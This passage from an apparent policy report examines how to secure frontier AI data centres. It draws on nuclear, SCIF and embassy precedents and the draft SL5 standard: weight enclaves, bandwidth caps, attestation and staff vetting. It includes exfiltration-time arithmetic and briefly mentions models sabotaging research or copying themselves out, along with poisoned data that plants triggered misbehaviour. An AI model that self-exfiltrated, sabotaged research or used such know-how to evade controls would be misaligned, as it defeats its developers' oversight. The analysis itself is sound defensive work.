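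The NRC's proposal would require applicants on both licensing routes to consider safety and security together from the design stage, as the advanced-reactor framework already does. The NRC reasons that early security features can cost much less than retrofits, as IAPS argued for AI sites. The proposal would also reward good design by exempting a plant from most of the physical protection rule if its owner could show that no attacker within the design basis threat could cause a harmful release, even if no guards or operators stepped in. The cyber and staff-screening rules would still apply.

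The agency expects the proposal to save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all for the industry. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC announcement that the old regulations reflected past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) says the plan would let owners dramatically weaken their defences to save money. Performance rules can work as well as fixed ones if the inspectors are good, so the cut in inspection hours makes the proposal look riskier.

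In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed the final rule as due on 23 November 2026. By September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave the expected date as 12 January 2027. The existing requirements stand until a final rule takes effect.

### Detection, delay and response

A simple race underlies these plans. Guards can interrupt an attack if

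time the attackers still need when the alarm sounds > time the guards need to respond

The Code of Federal Regulations applies the same idea to plants that rely on outside help, requiring the delay to last long enough for responders to arrive and stop the attack. The following figures are invented. Suppose that sensors either detect each step as it begins or miss it entirely.

| Step | Minutes it takes | Chance of detection | Minutes left when it begins |
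|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the fence | 1 | 70% | 9 |
| Cross the yard | 1 | 50% | 8 |
| Break into the building | 2 | 90% | 7 |
| Break into the inner room | 3 | 90% | 5 |
| Destroy the equipment | 2 | 100% | 2 |

If the guards need six minutes, including the time to check the alarm, they can win the race only after an alarm in one of the first three steps. The attackers escape interruption if all three sensors miss them:

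chance of interruption = 1 − (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 98.5%

If the guards take seven and a half minutes, an alarm at the building comes too late, and the chance of detecting the attackers in time drops to 1 − (0.3 × 0.5) = 85%. A stronger inner door that holds for one extra minute restores the original 98.5%, because attackers detected at the building then have eight minutes of work left. A fence that holds for an extra minute would not help, because delay only helps after detection, and attackers first detected at the building are already past the fence.

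The guards also have to win the fight, and if they do so nine times in ten, the overall chance of stopping the attack is 0.985 × 0.9, or about 89%. A real analysis repeats this calculation for many routes, because attackers will look for the weakest one. It also allows for an insider who switches off several sensors at once.

Guards have more time to stop a thief than a saboteur, because the thief must carry the nuclear material back out, while the saboteur has finished once the charge explodes.

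### When the target is a file

Most of the steps in the table don't apply if the target is a weights file. An attacker with a stolen administrator's password has no fence to cut or yard to cross, and may begin at the last step. Copying a 2-terabyte file at 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes, which is longer than the whole nuclear raid, and defenders can cut a network connection far faster than they can drive to a gate. In principle, then, they should easily be able to stop the theft.

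Defenders can interrupt a theft only if they detect it, however long the copying takes. Detection is harder on a network than at a fence, because the alarm has to pick out one transfer among thousands of legitimate ones rather than a person where nobody should be. A patient thief can also take the file in pieces over several weeks. Guards who stop a theft of plutonium halfway keep the plutonium, but a thief interrupted while copying a finished model keeps every piece already taken and can come back for the rest.

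Nuclear sites have further protection if their guards fail to stop a theft. Fuel plants keep accounts of their material, so a shortfall can reveal a theft that every sensor missed, and police can then search for the missing material. The nuclear approach can therefore tolerate some failures at the perimeter, but copying model weights leaves no shortfall to detect and no missing material to search for.

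The nuclear regulation also describes weapons and entry points in detail but describes the digital threat, where an AI site needs the most detail, only as "a cyber attack". An AI baseline would need to state which software flaws the attackers may know about, which suppliers they may have compromised and what access their insider has.

The nuclear approach applies much better to sabotage. Someone who wants to wreck a training site's transformers or cooling pumps has to reach them or get a bomb close to them, so guards have to stop the intruder in time, much as they do at a reactor. Reviewers could also use target sets. They would identify which combinations of pumps, power feeds and control computers would stop the site if lost, then check on the drawings whether one intruder or one fire could reach a whole combination. If so, designers could move a pump room at very little cost because it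 hasn't been built yet.

The public has less reason to insist on such protection, though, because a ruined training run mainly costs its owner money, whereas a damaged reactor can harm its neighbours. Quiet tampering with a model could harm the people who later use it, but it is more like theft than a raid because it may trigger no alarm and give guards no chance to intervene.

### Compliance regimes compared

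Even a well-chosen threat does little unless someone can make companies prepare for it. At RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared seven US security regimes from industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They combined the case studies with expert interviews and found four elements that a working regime needs:

- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it
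- security requirements
- ways to verify compliance, such as audits
- ways to enforce it, such as penalties or the loss of a benefit

Where one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and security gaps become more common. They also recommend matching the burden to each company's risk and capacity, and involving the companies in the design.

The NRC has all four, but it is losing expertise. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more posts. One commissioner told Congress that the most experienced people had left. Such losses do the most damage to rules that rely on an inspector's judgement.

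The federal programme for chemical sites shows how enforcement can fail. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security required sites that held listed chemicals above set amounts to report them. It sorted the high-risk sites into four tiers and reviewed their security plans. Holding the chemicals triggered the review, so a plant could already be built by the time the review began, and the department could not reject a plan just because it lacked a particular measure. Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, which ended the inspections and the department's power to enforce the plans. The NRC's authority does not depend on renewal, and a reactor cannot legally run without an NRC licence.

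For AI developers, Mitch and colleagues outline three compliance regimes and a looser voluntary arrangement:

| Model | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law covers all high-risk developers; a new institute in the Commerce Department enforces it | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers who want government business must meet security standards | Medium | Medium | Medium |
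| Industry certification | An industry consortium sets standards and certifies members that pass an outside audit | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices and draw on shared intelligence and expertise | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. The pattern is partly built in, since a regime that can compel everyone will score higher on compliance than one that companies may ignore. The table also assumes the government would run its regime competently. An understaffed institute could impose the same burden but provide much less security.

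Mitch and colleagues compare three compliance regimes without recommending one, because they think the choice depends on how dangerous frontier AI is likely to become. A real prospect of catastrophe may justify the government-enforced model, and a milder view may justify one of the others. For protection against states, their analysis supports the government-enforced model, the only one whose outlined requirements explicitly include defence against nation-states, which the nuclear rules leave out. That model also includes break-in tests by government specialists, which are the nearest equivalent to a mock attack, and the power to suspend a developer's operations.

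Its procedure begins when a developer registers a model. The regulator then assigns a risk tier, reviews the developer's security plan and carries out inspections. By then the training site may already be running, with the shielding and cabling in place. A legislature that also wanted the building reviewed would have to add an earlier trigger, such as a construction permit application or a large chip order.

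## Secure rooms for classified information: approval before construction

The United States already reviews some buildings before construction to protect information that a spy could copy. Its intelligence agencies may handle sensitive compartmented information, the most closely held kind of classified information, only in an approved space called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). A SCIF can be one office, a whole building or a compartment on a ship. The rules are meant to prevent signals from escaping and spies from planting devices.

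The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), better known as Directive 705, contains the basic rules in a few pages. The construction details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

### From first request to accreditation

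Each intelligence agency has an accrediting official who approves its SCIFs. The approval process begins as soon as the agency knows it needs a SCIF. The project team should take its security plans to the official before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts. It can submit a checklist with the concept, and the official may reject the concept or ask for changes. If the official objects at this stage, the team can still move the SCIF to another floor or another town.

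The official and a site security manager then assess the threats, including who occupies the neighbouring buildings. For sites abroad, they use a classified State Department list that rates the technical threat in each city. The rating affects the walls, the choice of builders and the purchase of materials. Within the United States, most projects start from the same standard requirements. Designers of these rooms therefore work from a standard wall and a local assessment, not from an official list of attackers like the one nuclear designers use.

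The site security manager also writes a construction security plan, which covers access to the site, searches, and protection of the drawings. The owner may not award the building contract until the official has approved this plan. American companies should do the work with US citizens, though they may also employ permanent residents. If other foreigners take part, the official must make sure extra safeguards are in place. The manager inspects the site during construction and reports any violation within three business days.

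Under TEMPEST, the US programme against stray signals, a specialist reviews the plans and can call for shielding, which the designers must include as far as practicable. Construction can start only after the accrediting official has approved the final design.

When the building is finished, the team tests the alarms and soundproofing and submits the results with the other records. The official can still refuse accreditation, in which case the agency may not discuss or store the secrets there. For SCIFs abroad, the official can grant interim accreditation while either the final inspection or some of the paperwork is outstanding.

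If an owner cannot follow a standard exactly, the accrediting official can accept a different method that protects at least as well. Otherwise the owner needs a waiver from the head of the agency or one other senior official, who must not be the accrediting official. Even a SCIF that exceeds the standard needs a waiver. Uniformity lets agencies use each other's SCIFs, provided these were accredited without a waiver.

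Accreditation can lapse or end. Owners test the alarms twice a year. A SCIF that comes up for re-accreditation must meet the current rules unless it has a waiver. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICS 705-2*, a SCIF that lost its accreditation less than a year ago can regain it once under the original standards, provided the owner kept it secure at the Secret level and it passes a new inspection. Directive 705 originally let older SCIFs follow their old standards until re-accreditation. In January 2025, the Director of National Intelligence set a deadline for all SCIFs in the United States to meet Directive 705, according to the Security Industry Association (2026).

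### Walls, openings and alarms

The secure perimeter runs all the way round the SCIF, including above and below it. The main requirements for a SCIF in the United States are:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Walls | Typically three layers of wallboard with sound-absorbing fill, sealed from the true floor to the true ceiling |
| Floor and ceiling | The same resistance to force and sound as the walls |
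| Doors | One main entrance; an alarm on every door |
| Windows | As few as possible, and none that open; alarms and protection against break-ins within 18 feet of the ground |
| Ducts | Bars or a grille on most openings larger than 96 square inches, about the size of an A4 sheet |
| Electricity | Preferably a single entry point |
| Sound | Normal speech unintelligible outside; stricter limits for rooms with loudspeakers |
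| Alarm response | 15 minutes if staff lock the secrets in approved containers; 5 minutes if the secrets stay out and the site has no outer layer of security |

Standard SCIF walls are made of ordinary building materials. The builder adds steel mesh or plywood if classified material will be left out, rather than locked away, in a SCIF that has no outer security such as a fenced compound or a controlled building. Abroad, these reinforced walls must resist a break-in for five minutes. But the motion sensors are normally inside the SCIF, so an intruder cutting through a wall may not set off an alarm until the five minutes have passed. That helps explain why agencies abroad may generally leave classified material out only where cleared Americans are present day and night.

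Soundproofing protects only against accidental overhearing. Deliberate eavesdropping calls for other measures, such as searches for hidden devices. To contain radio signals, builders can put metal foil in the walls and treat the windows. They may also have to earth metal pipes or fit them with a non-conducting section, because pipes can carry signals out of the building.

Some SCIFs do not need radio shielding. The emanations specialist considers how weak the signals are at the edge of the inspectable space, the surrounding area in which an eavesdropper could not practically operate unnoticed. A large, well-controlled plot can therefore replace some of the shielding, if the owner buys enough land at the start.

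### The bugged embassy in Moscow

In 1972, the United States agreed to let Soviet contractors build its new embassy in Moscow with Soviet materials. Construction began in 1979. The contractors cast concrete parts off-site, with no Americans watching. On site, 20 to 30 Americans supervised more than 800 Soviet workers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012). The American blueprints labelled the offices by name, so the builders knew where the sensitive work would be done.

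The Soviet Union was much more careful with its own new embassy in Washington, where about 30 of its officials watched about 100 American workers. After finding a bug in a toilet partition, the Soviet officials inspected all materials on arrival. They accepted precast concrete only if workers made it on site in front of them, and they X-rayed the structural steel at an extra cost of $50,000 (Kessler, 1987, *The Secrets of Mount Alto*).

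In 1982, specialists from the US National Security Agency examined the unfinished US embassy building in Moscow and found it "honeycombed with insecurities". The Americans stopped construction on 17 August 1985, with the building 65% complete. Investigators found bugs where steel beams met, reinforcing bars that worked as transmitters, and a power source inside a wall. Workers had also thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse scanners and metal detectors. Intelligence sources said the pillars, walls and floors were huge listening devices, and hundreds of tiny bugs were decoys (Los Angeles Times' *Tiny U.S. Embassy ‘Bugs’ Called Decoys for Big Ones*).

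The argument about what to do next lasted longer than the construction. In 1987, the Senate Intelligence Committee recommended demolition, while former defence secretary James Schlesinger proposed replacing only the top three of the eight floors. Dan Mica, a member of Congress, said that securing the building would cost about $90 million and take at least five years (Los Angeles Times, 1987). President Reagan chose demolition in 1988. The Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State* put the cost of a new building at up to $300 million.

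In December 1991, the head of the KGB gave the US ambassador a map of the bugs, but the ambassador replied that people would suspect the KGB head of leaving out a quarter of them. Even with the map, the Americans had no practical way to prove that a finished concrete frame was free of bugs.

Congress approved $240 million for a partial rebuild in 1994. Contractors with top-secret clearances took the building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse for sensitive work. The lower floors became space for the public and other low-security uses. Armed guards escorted the materials from Finland. The embassy opened in May 2000, almost fifteen years after the halt, at a total cost of more than $370 million. Figures for the original building range from the Senate committee's $23 million to the nearly $100 million for design and construction in the Los Angeles Times' *Millions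 Needed to Salvage New U.S. Moscow Embassy*, all far more than the Soviet bill for X-raying steel. This range makes any ratio between the original and final costs unreliable.

Since December 1987, U.S. law has also required the Secretary of State to submit a certification to Congress before construction or major renovation begins on a foreign building meant for classified work. The certification covers the security of the construction project, protection inside the finished building and a plan for later checks. The Secretary must consult the head of the intelligence community, who must put any disagreement in writing. A 1986 law reserves most large or security-sensitive embassy projects for American companies and restricts contractors' access to blueprints. That law dealt with embassy security in general, so Moscow was not its only cause.

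Today's specifications for SCIFs abroad would prevent much of what happened in Moscow. They ban workers from the highest-threat countries and generally leave the finishing work to cleared Americans. Parts that nobody can inspect must travel in tamper-evident containers or with an escort, and builders may not use a shipment in the SCIF if the escort loses sight of it.

Buyers can also choose ordinary building materials at random, so that the supplier does not know which pieces will go into the SCIF. In countries with a high technical threat, they may take up to 25% of the general stock this way without inspecting each piece, compared with 35% elsewhere. Suppose a supplier has bugged two of 100 identical beams. If the buyer picks 25 for the SCIF, the chance of avoiding both is

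(75 ÷ 100) × (74 ÷ 99) = 56%

With 35 beams, the chance drops to 42%. The supplier could bug more beams, but that would make it more likely that someone finds one.

### A secure room the size of a training cluster

AI sites could adopt the order of approvals with little change. The accrediting official's strongest power is to keep secrets out of an unapproved building, and the AI equivalent would be a ban on loading the weights before approval. A government would need a new law or a contract to impose that ban, because the weights belong to a company. Intelligence agencies approve their own SCIFs, but they have a stronger incentive to be strict than companies do, because they suffer when their secrets leak. That is a reason for caution about the draft Security Level 5 standard, in which Thiergart and colleagues adapt these rules and allow the company's own security chief to accredit the site.

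The physical rules are harder to apply. During training, the weights are spread across the whole cluster, so the secure perimeter would have to enclose the entire computer hall. Transformers and cooling machinery could stay outside, but the power and cooling they supply would still have to cross the perimeter. Operators of a site drawing hundreds of megawatts will probably want several separate power feeds for reliability, while the SCIF rules recommend a single entry point.

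Liquid cooling needs much smaller openings in the perimeter than air cooling. A hall that produces 100 megawatts of heat needs about 1,100 square metres of openings for incoming air, and as much again for outgoing air, if the air warms by 15°C and moves at 5 metres per second. Water that warms by 10°C and flows at 3 metres per second can carry the same heat through pipes with a total cross-section of only 0.8 square metres in each direction. A designer who wants continuous shielding should therefore choose liquid cooling early and plan for the signals that metal pipes can carry.

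Hardware in a large cluster fails daily, so technicians will be in the hall at most hours. SCIF alarms mainly protect empty rooms, and their motion sensors aren't useful while people are working. A busy hall would depend more on door checks, escorts, and perhaps alarm zones that staff can arm separately. The rule allows each zone one false alarm every 30 days, so a hall with 60 zones could have two a day. A five-minute response would still be fast enough to interrupt a file transfer that takes almost half an hour, provided an alarm goes off.

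Supervising contractors is also difficult at this scale. The Soviet Union had roughly one supervisor for every three workers in Washington, while the United States had at best one for every 27 in Moscow. At the Soviet ratio, a training site with 5,000 construction workers would need about 1,500 supervisors. A developer could avoid needing many of them by finishing the outer building first and restricting access only when work on the secure hall begins. This would be riskier if the workers on the outer building had already laid the hall's floor and cables.

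Random purchasing would work for cables, pumps and ordinary drives, which many customers buy. It would help much less with accelerators, because a company that orders 100,000 of them cannot hide from the manufacturer where they are going. The buyer would need to inspect samples and have some way to check what the chips are running.

Published figures are little help in setting a budget, because the Moscow totals include demolition and rebuilding in a hostile capital and can't be scaled to a new computer hall in Texas. Directive 705 sets no time limit for the official's decisions, so a developer can't use it to estimate the delay. If shielding the whole hall proves too expensive, designers could start with the much smaller rooms that hold the encryption keys, which are a more likely target for this kind of eavesdropping.

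## The draft Security Level 5 standard for AI data centres

In March 2026, the Security Level 5 Task Force published a draft standard that applies the rules for secure government rooms to AI sites and adds rules for networks, chips, staff and suppliers. The Task Force is a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. In May 2025, Thiergart put its size at around 40 people. By the time of the draft, its technical side alone had 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, among others. Their help is not an endorsement and does not commit their employers to anything.

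The group posted version 0.1 of the draft on the preprint server arXiv in May. A web copy from Thiergart and colleagues, updated on 4 June, has the same version number. No version 0.2 appears to have followed.

### The attacker and the likely target

The draft assumes an attacker at OC5, the top level of RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

Thiergart and colleagues also have in mind a company whose models are close to doing AI research without human help. They argue that such a model's value would come increasingly from research inside the company and less from customers. Foreign states would have strong reasons to steal it or stop a rival from having it. The whole design follows from this scenario, because a model used mainly by its own developer needs to send much less data to the outside world.

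The draft is broader in scope than RAND's 2024 report. Besides model weights, it covers the models' inputs and outputs, and research and software that could help a rival build an equivalent model. It addresses tampering and outages as well as theft. Each company decides which of its models the standard covers by setting its own capability threshold. The draft treats models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the data centre as an insider threat, but version 0.1 contains no measures aimed specifically at them. The Task Force expects the defences against states to provide much of the protection against such models.

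### Work that has to start years ahead

Version 0.1 is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. It contains 43 controls, which the Task Force picked because they take a long time to put in place. Fourteen concern buying equipment and managing suppliers, and eleven concern networks and communications. The rules for the building are in a separate chapter because the NIST catalogue has no direct equivalent to them. A complete standard would need many more controls, and the Task Force plans to build it on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret.

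The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also recommends an overlay for AI data centres. It found that current standards for data centres outside classified sites rarely recommend enough protection against emanations, a gap the SL5 draft is meant to fill.

The Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, and wants a company to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Two pages from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that housed the project, give different activation times. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months, while *Lisa Thiergart*, a staff profile, gives one to three months. None of these figures appears to be based on a published trial.

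Six months would match RAND's most optimistic estimate for adding SL3 controls, but only because the clock for SL5 starts after most of the hard work is over. The draft has no construction timetable. Its requirements suggest roughly this order:

| What the owner has to settle | Latest sensible time |
|---|---|
| A site with enough power for a whole training run | Before buying the land |
| Shielded enclosure, secure entrances and protected cable routes | Before construction |
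| Security features inside the accelerators | Before the chip maker finishes the design |
| Staff vetting and a team that can run it | Well before activation |
| Cutting outside connections, signing code, setting the bandwidth cap | During the six months |

Activating SL5 does not protect weights that a spy has already copied from an ordinary network. A company would therefore have to activate SL5 before training a model that needs it, which means predicting the model's abilities in advance.

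Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028. That is also the earlier of the two years in which SL5 is supposed to become possible. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

### A network inside a network

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several buildings, including an office in San Francisco, provided every building meets the same rules. Traffic between buildings must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. If a spy knows a flaw in one device, the other still hides the traffic.

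The weight enclaves are inside this network and hold the weights and the machines that use them directly. Training, fine-tuning, running a model and studying its internal workings take place there. Experiments that AI models design and carry out run elsewhere in the SL5 network, in confined environments with limited privileges.

An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write code interactively inside it, presumably because someone who could type commands there could improvise a way to copy the weights. Outside the enclaves, researchers can still try out unreviewed code.

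Each enclave has to fit within one facility. A company can have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. When it needs to move more data than the bandwidth cap allows, it has to carry the data on encrypted drives. The weights could also be stolen through these drives, so couriers and encryption keys need as much protection as the network boundary.

The Task Force calls the enclaves air-gapped even though they have a network connection, which the term normally rules out. Code and questions go in and the model's answers come out through a controlled boundary, and how well the weights are protected depends heavily on how much that boundary lets through.

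### The building and its approval

The draft divides a site into red zones, where people and machines can reach protected information, and black zones, which have no network path to it. Every computer and desk on the SL5 network must be in a red zone.

Red zones follow the Directive 705 rules for walls, shielding and alarms. They have no windows unless a safety code requires them. They have dedicated power equipment to stop spies from learning anything through the electricity supply. Everyone enters through a vestibule with two interlocking doors. The draft standard forbids wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing inside.

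Within the enclaves, the racks that process protected models need their own shielding. It must weaken escaping signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power to one ten-billionth. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a red zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit even if the traffic is encrypted. The ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

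Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a weight enclave needs its own racks, room or building. They also leave open how much shielding the racks need and how far separate red zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression. These choices affect the floor plan, so a developer who starts building now has to guess or follow the strictest reading.

The company accredits its own site, through its chief security officer or site security manager. It also decides which parts of Directive 705 apply and how fast data may leave an enclave. The Task Force's open questions also include whether self-accreditation gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

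The draft is probably not enough on its own for a permit or a government contract. An authority that wanted to rely on it would have to send its own assessors, and the methods for such assessments are immature. In a ranking exercise reported in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts ranked better protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Three of the paper's researchers work for Irregular, which sells such assessments. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

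### How the bandwidth cap works

A cap on outbound bandwidth makes use of the size of the weights. The time a thief needs is

time = file size ÷ outbound rate

Copying two terabytes (16 trillion bits) at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The rates below are illustrative because the Task Force has not published a figure. The last column assumes the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size.

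| Outbound rate | 2 terabytes | Compressed to 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 32 megabits per second | 5.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

Hardware at the boundary enforces the cap on outgoing data, so an intruder who has taken over the computers inside can't raise it. A low enough cap keeps most of the weights inside even if every alarm fails, whereas guards at a nuclear site need an alarm before they can stop a thief. Monitoring still helps because it gives the company a chance to stop the theft long before all the weights have left.

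A designer can turn the formula round. Suppose the company wants to keep even a compressed copy from leaving for a year, by which time it expects to have a better model. The cap then has to be

4 trillion bits ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 127 kilobits per second

That is hundreds of times slower than an ordinary home connection. A company that expected better compression, or wanted the model to stay secret for longer, would have to set the rate even lower.

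The time needed to steal a model depends on how many enclaves hold a copy as well as on the outbound rate of each. If five enclaves hold the same model and a thief controls all of them, the thief can take a different fifth from each and finish in 37 days instead of 185. Reviewers therefore need to add up the outbound rates of every place that holds a copy, including places outside the site they are reviewing.

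For research methods, which a cap can't contain, the draft relies on its other measures.

### Why the cap suits research better than mass service

Thiergart and colleagues make the cap conditional on the protected model being much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. If it isn't, they say, the company needs other controls.

A busy public service breaks this assumption. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token takes up roughly four bytes as English text. If a service sends out one million tokens a second, its boundary has to let through

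1,000,000 × 4 × 8 = 32 million bits per second

At the same 32 megabits per second, a thief could take the full weights out in 5.8 days, or a compressed copy in 1.4. But the thief would have to displace all the real answers to move data that fast, and customers would complain within minutes. A thief who hid the weights in a tenth of the traffic would need 58 days, or about two weeks for the compressed copy. Both are still fast for a state operation that can last years.

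One thousand researchers who each receive 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, need only 640 kilobits per second in total. Even using all of that bandwidth, a thief would need 289 days to extract the full weights file and 72 days to extract the compressed one. The difference arises because each new customer adds to the output while the weights file stays the same size.

The estimate for researchers assumes that people read the output. Automated research would involve large numbers of AI agents, which read and write much faster, so a company could outgrow a tight cap without a single outside customer. The draft suggests several ways to save bandwidth:

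- put machines that need a lot of the model's output inside the enclave
- remove the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and send out only the answer
- combine results inside the enclave and send out a summary
- let the protected model write only a high-level plan, which less capable models outside the enclave then carry out

If nine tenths of the tokens in the million-token example were reasoning that stayed inside, the boundary would need to carry only 3.2 megabits per second, and copying the full file out at that rate would take 58 days. These methods can therefore matter as much as the strength of the cap.

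The public can't reach anything on the SL5 network, so a company that wants to sell access to a protected model has to put a copy somewhere else, under different protections. SL5 as drafted therefore works much better for a model that its developer hasn't released yet, or never plans to release, than for a commercial product.

### Chips that shut out their host

Encryption can protect weights in storage and on a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Anyone who controls the machine may then be able to read them. An accelerator normally sits in a server with a general-purpose processor, the host, which runs the operating system and loads work onto the accelerator. The host runs far more software than the accelerator needs, which makes it easier to break into.

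Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted and isolated from the host while a chip works on it. Before anyone sends the weights to such a chip, it has to prove what it is, which is the purpose of attestation. In the form that the SL5 draft requires, the process goes like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the accelerator, where the host cannot read it.
2. When the accelerator starts up, it takes a cryptographic fingerprint of its own firmware, the basic software that controls it.
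3. It signs the fingerprint with a protected key and sends it to whoever holds the weights.
4. The holder checks that the signature belongs to a genuine accelerator and that the firmware is an approved version.
5. If both checks succeed, the holder sends the weights in encrypted form. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory, and only then decrypts them.
6. When results have to leave, the accelerator encrypts them before it lets the host back in.

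Accelerators must also encrypt the data they exchange, because a model too big for one chip runs on many, with data constantly passing over the links between them.

Attestation could also tie a model to particular machines after it leaves the training site. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one attempt, the company OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it could show how the checks would work together but not how well the hardware resists an attack.

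Commercial accelerators offer some of these features but don't meet the draft standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the host's processor to isolate memory and check code, so they can't exclude the host on their own. Chip makers also don't promise protection against physical attacks.

Current products also have no defence against what the Task Force calls composition attacks. Each approved operation may be harmless, but a compromised host could run them in an order that leaks pieces of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, firmware on the accelerator checks that operations run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, a company can merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these don't leak data, alone or in combination. The company could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but its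 programmers would have to write and check more complicated software.

A buyer has to raise these requirements while the chip is still being designed, because security features take years to develop. A developer who is too late for one generation of chips can only try for the next.

The expert rankings from the exercise by Gekker and colleagues are consistent with this. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth, but neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that accounted for how hard the work is and how much others are already doing.

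### What physical attacks change

University researchers showed in 2025 that some of these features give little protection against physical tampering. They put cheap home-made circuit boards between a server's processor and its memory chips, then recorded or altered the encrypted traffic. In some of the attacks, they recovered keys that the processor uses for attestation. Someone with those keys can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one and receive secrets that their owner would not knowingly have sent to it.

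The attacks don't transfer directly to every accelerator. Large AI chips usually have their main memory in the same package as the processor, where a probe is harder to attach than on a separate memory module. But when an accelerator relies on the host for part of its protection, as Blackwell does, a successful attack on the host weakens the accelerator too.

This attack requires access to the machine, at least for a while. A company that rents computers in someone else's building has to trust the landlord's staff with that access. An intruder would find it much harder to fit a circuit board unseen in a guarded hall where nobody works alone. A data centre therefore needs both confidential computing, which defends against a remote intruder who controls the host, and physical security, which defends against people who could tamper with the chips.

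Technicians are the weak point in this arrangement because they replace broken hardware every day and so have a legitimate reason to handle it. The draft therefore also calls for chips that detect tampering wherever data is unencrypted, and suggests that they might respond by erasing the data. A backdoor installed at the factory would defeat all these protections. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, to check that memory isolation and attestation work and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Such tests would catch broken features but could easily miss a backdoor designed to escape detection.

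### Private vetting against state spies

Government secure rooms require security clearances. A private company can't issue these, so the Task Force has written five sensitivity levels for staff, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights.

Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. The company checks it against sources that private employers may lawfully use. At the two highest levels, it also interviews the person and their referees. Obligations grow with each level. Staff at SenL-3 report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions after they leave. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

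Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. One way to enforce this is to split a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a red zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two people in one hall day and night takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time posts, excluding repairs.

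The escort rule causes a larger problem. Every desk on the SL5 network has to be in a red zone, including those in the San Francisco office. Taken literally, the rule means that each researcher who works there needs either SenL-5 status or a SenL-5 colleague escorting them all day. The first option would give the highest level of trust to hundreds of people who never handle the weights, and the second would be extremely expensive. A later version will presumably need different rules for offices and computer halls.

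Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against this attacker. Companies lack the government's intelligence about who works for a foreign service. Laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely companies monitor staff, and the Task Force has not worked out equivalent screening for foreign citizens or offices abroad.

Government help could fill part of the gap. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. According to Just Security, the possible help listed in the memorandum included "assisting with personnel vetting". The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better government background checks for AI staff tenth in cost-effectiveness.

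A commentator in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) draws a broader conclusion from these limits, calling it "a recipe for failure" to make companies defend themselves against a determined state. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and no longer as a private business decision. The case for government involvement is strong for vetting, because companies cannot buy access to intelligence files. It is weaker for walls and network boundaries, which a company can build itself given a clear specification.

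### Letting data in

An isolated network still needs training data, research papers, software and test questions from outside, and any of these could contain an attack. Someone might plant text that trains a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input, or write code that deceives the AI system reviewing it.

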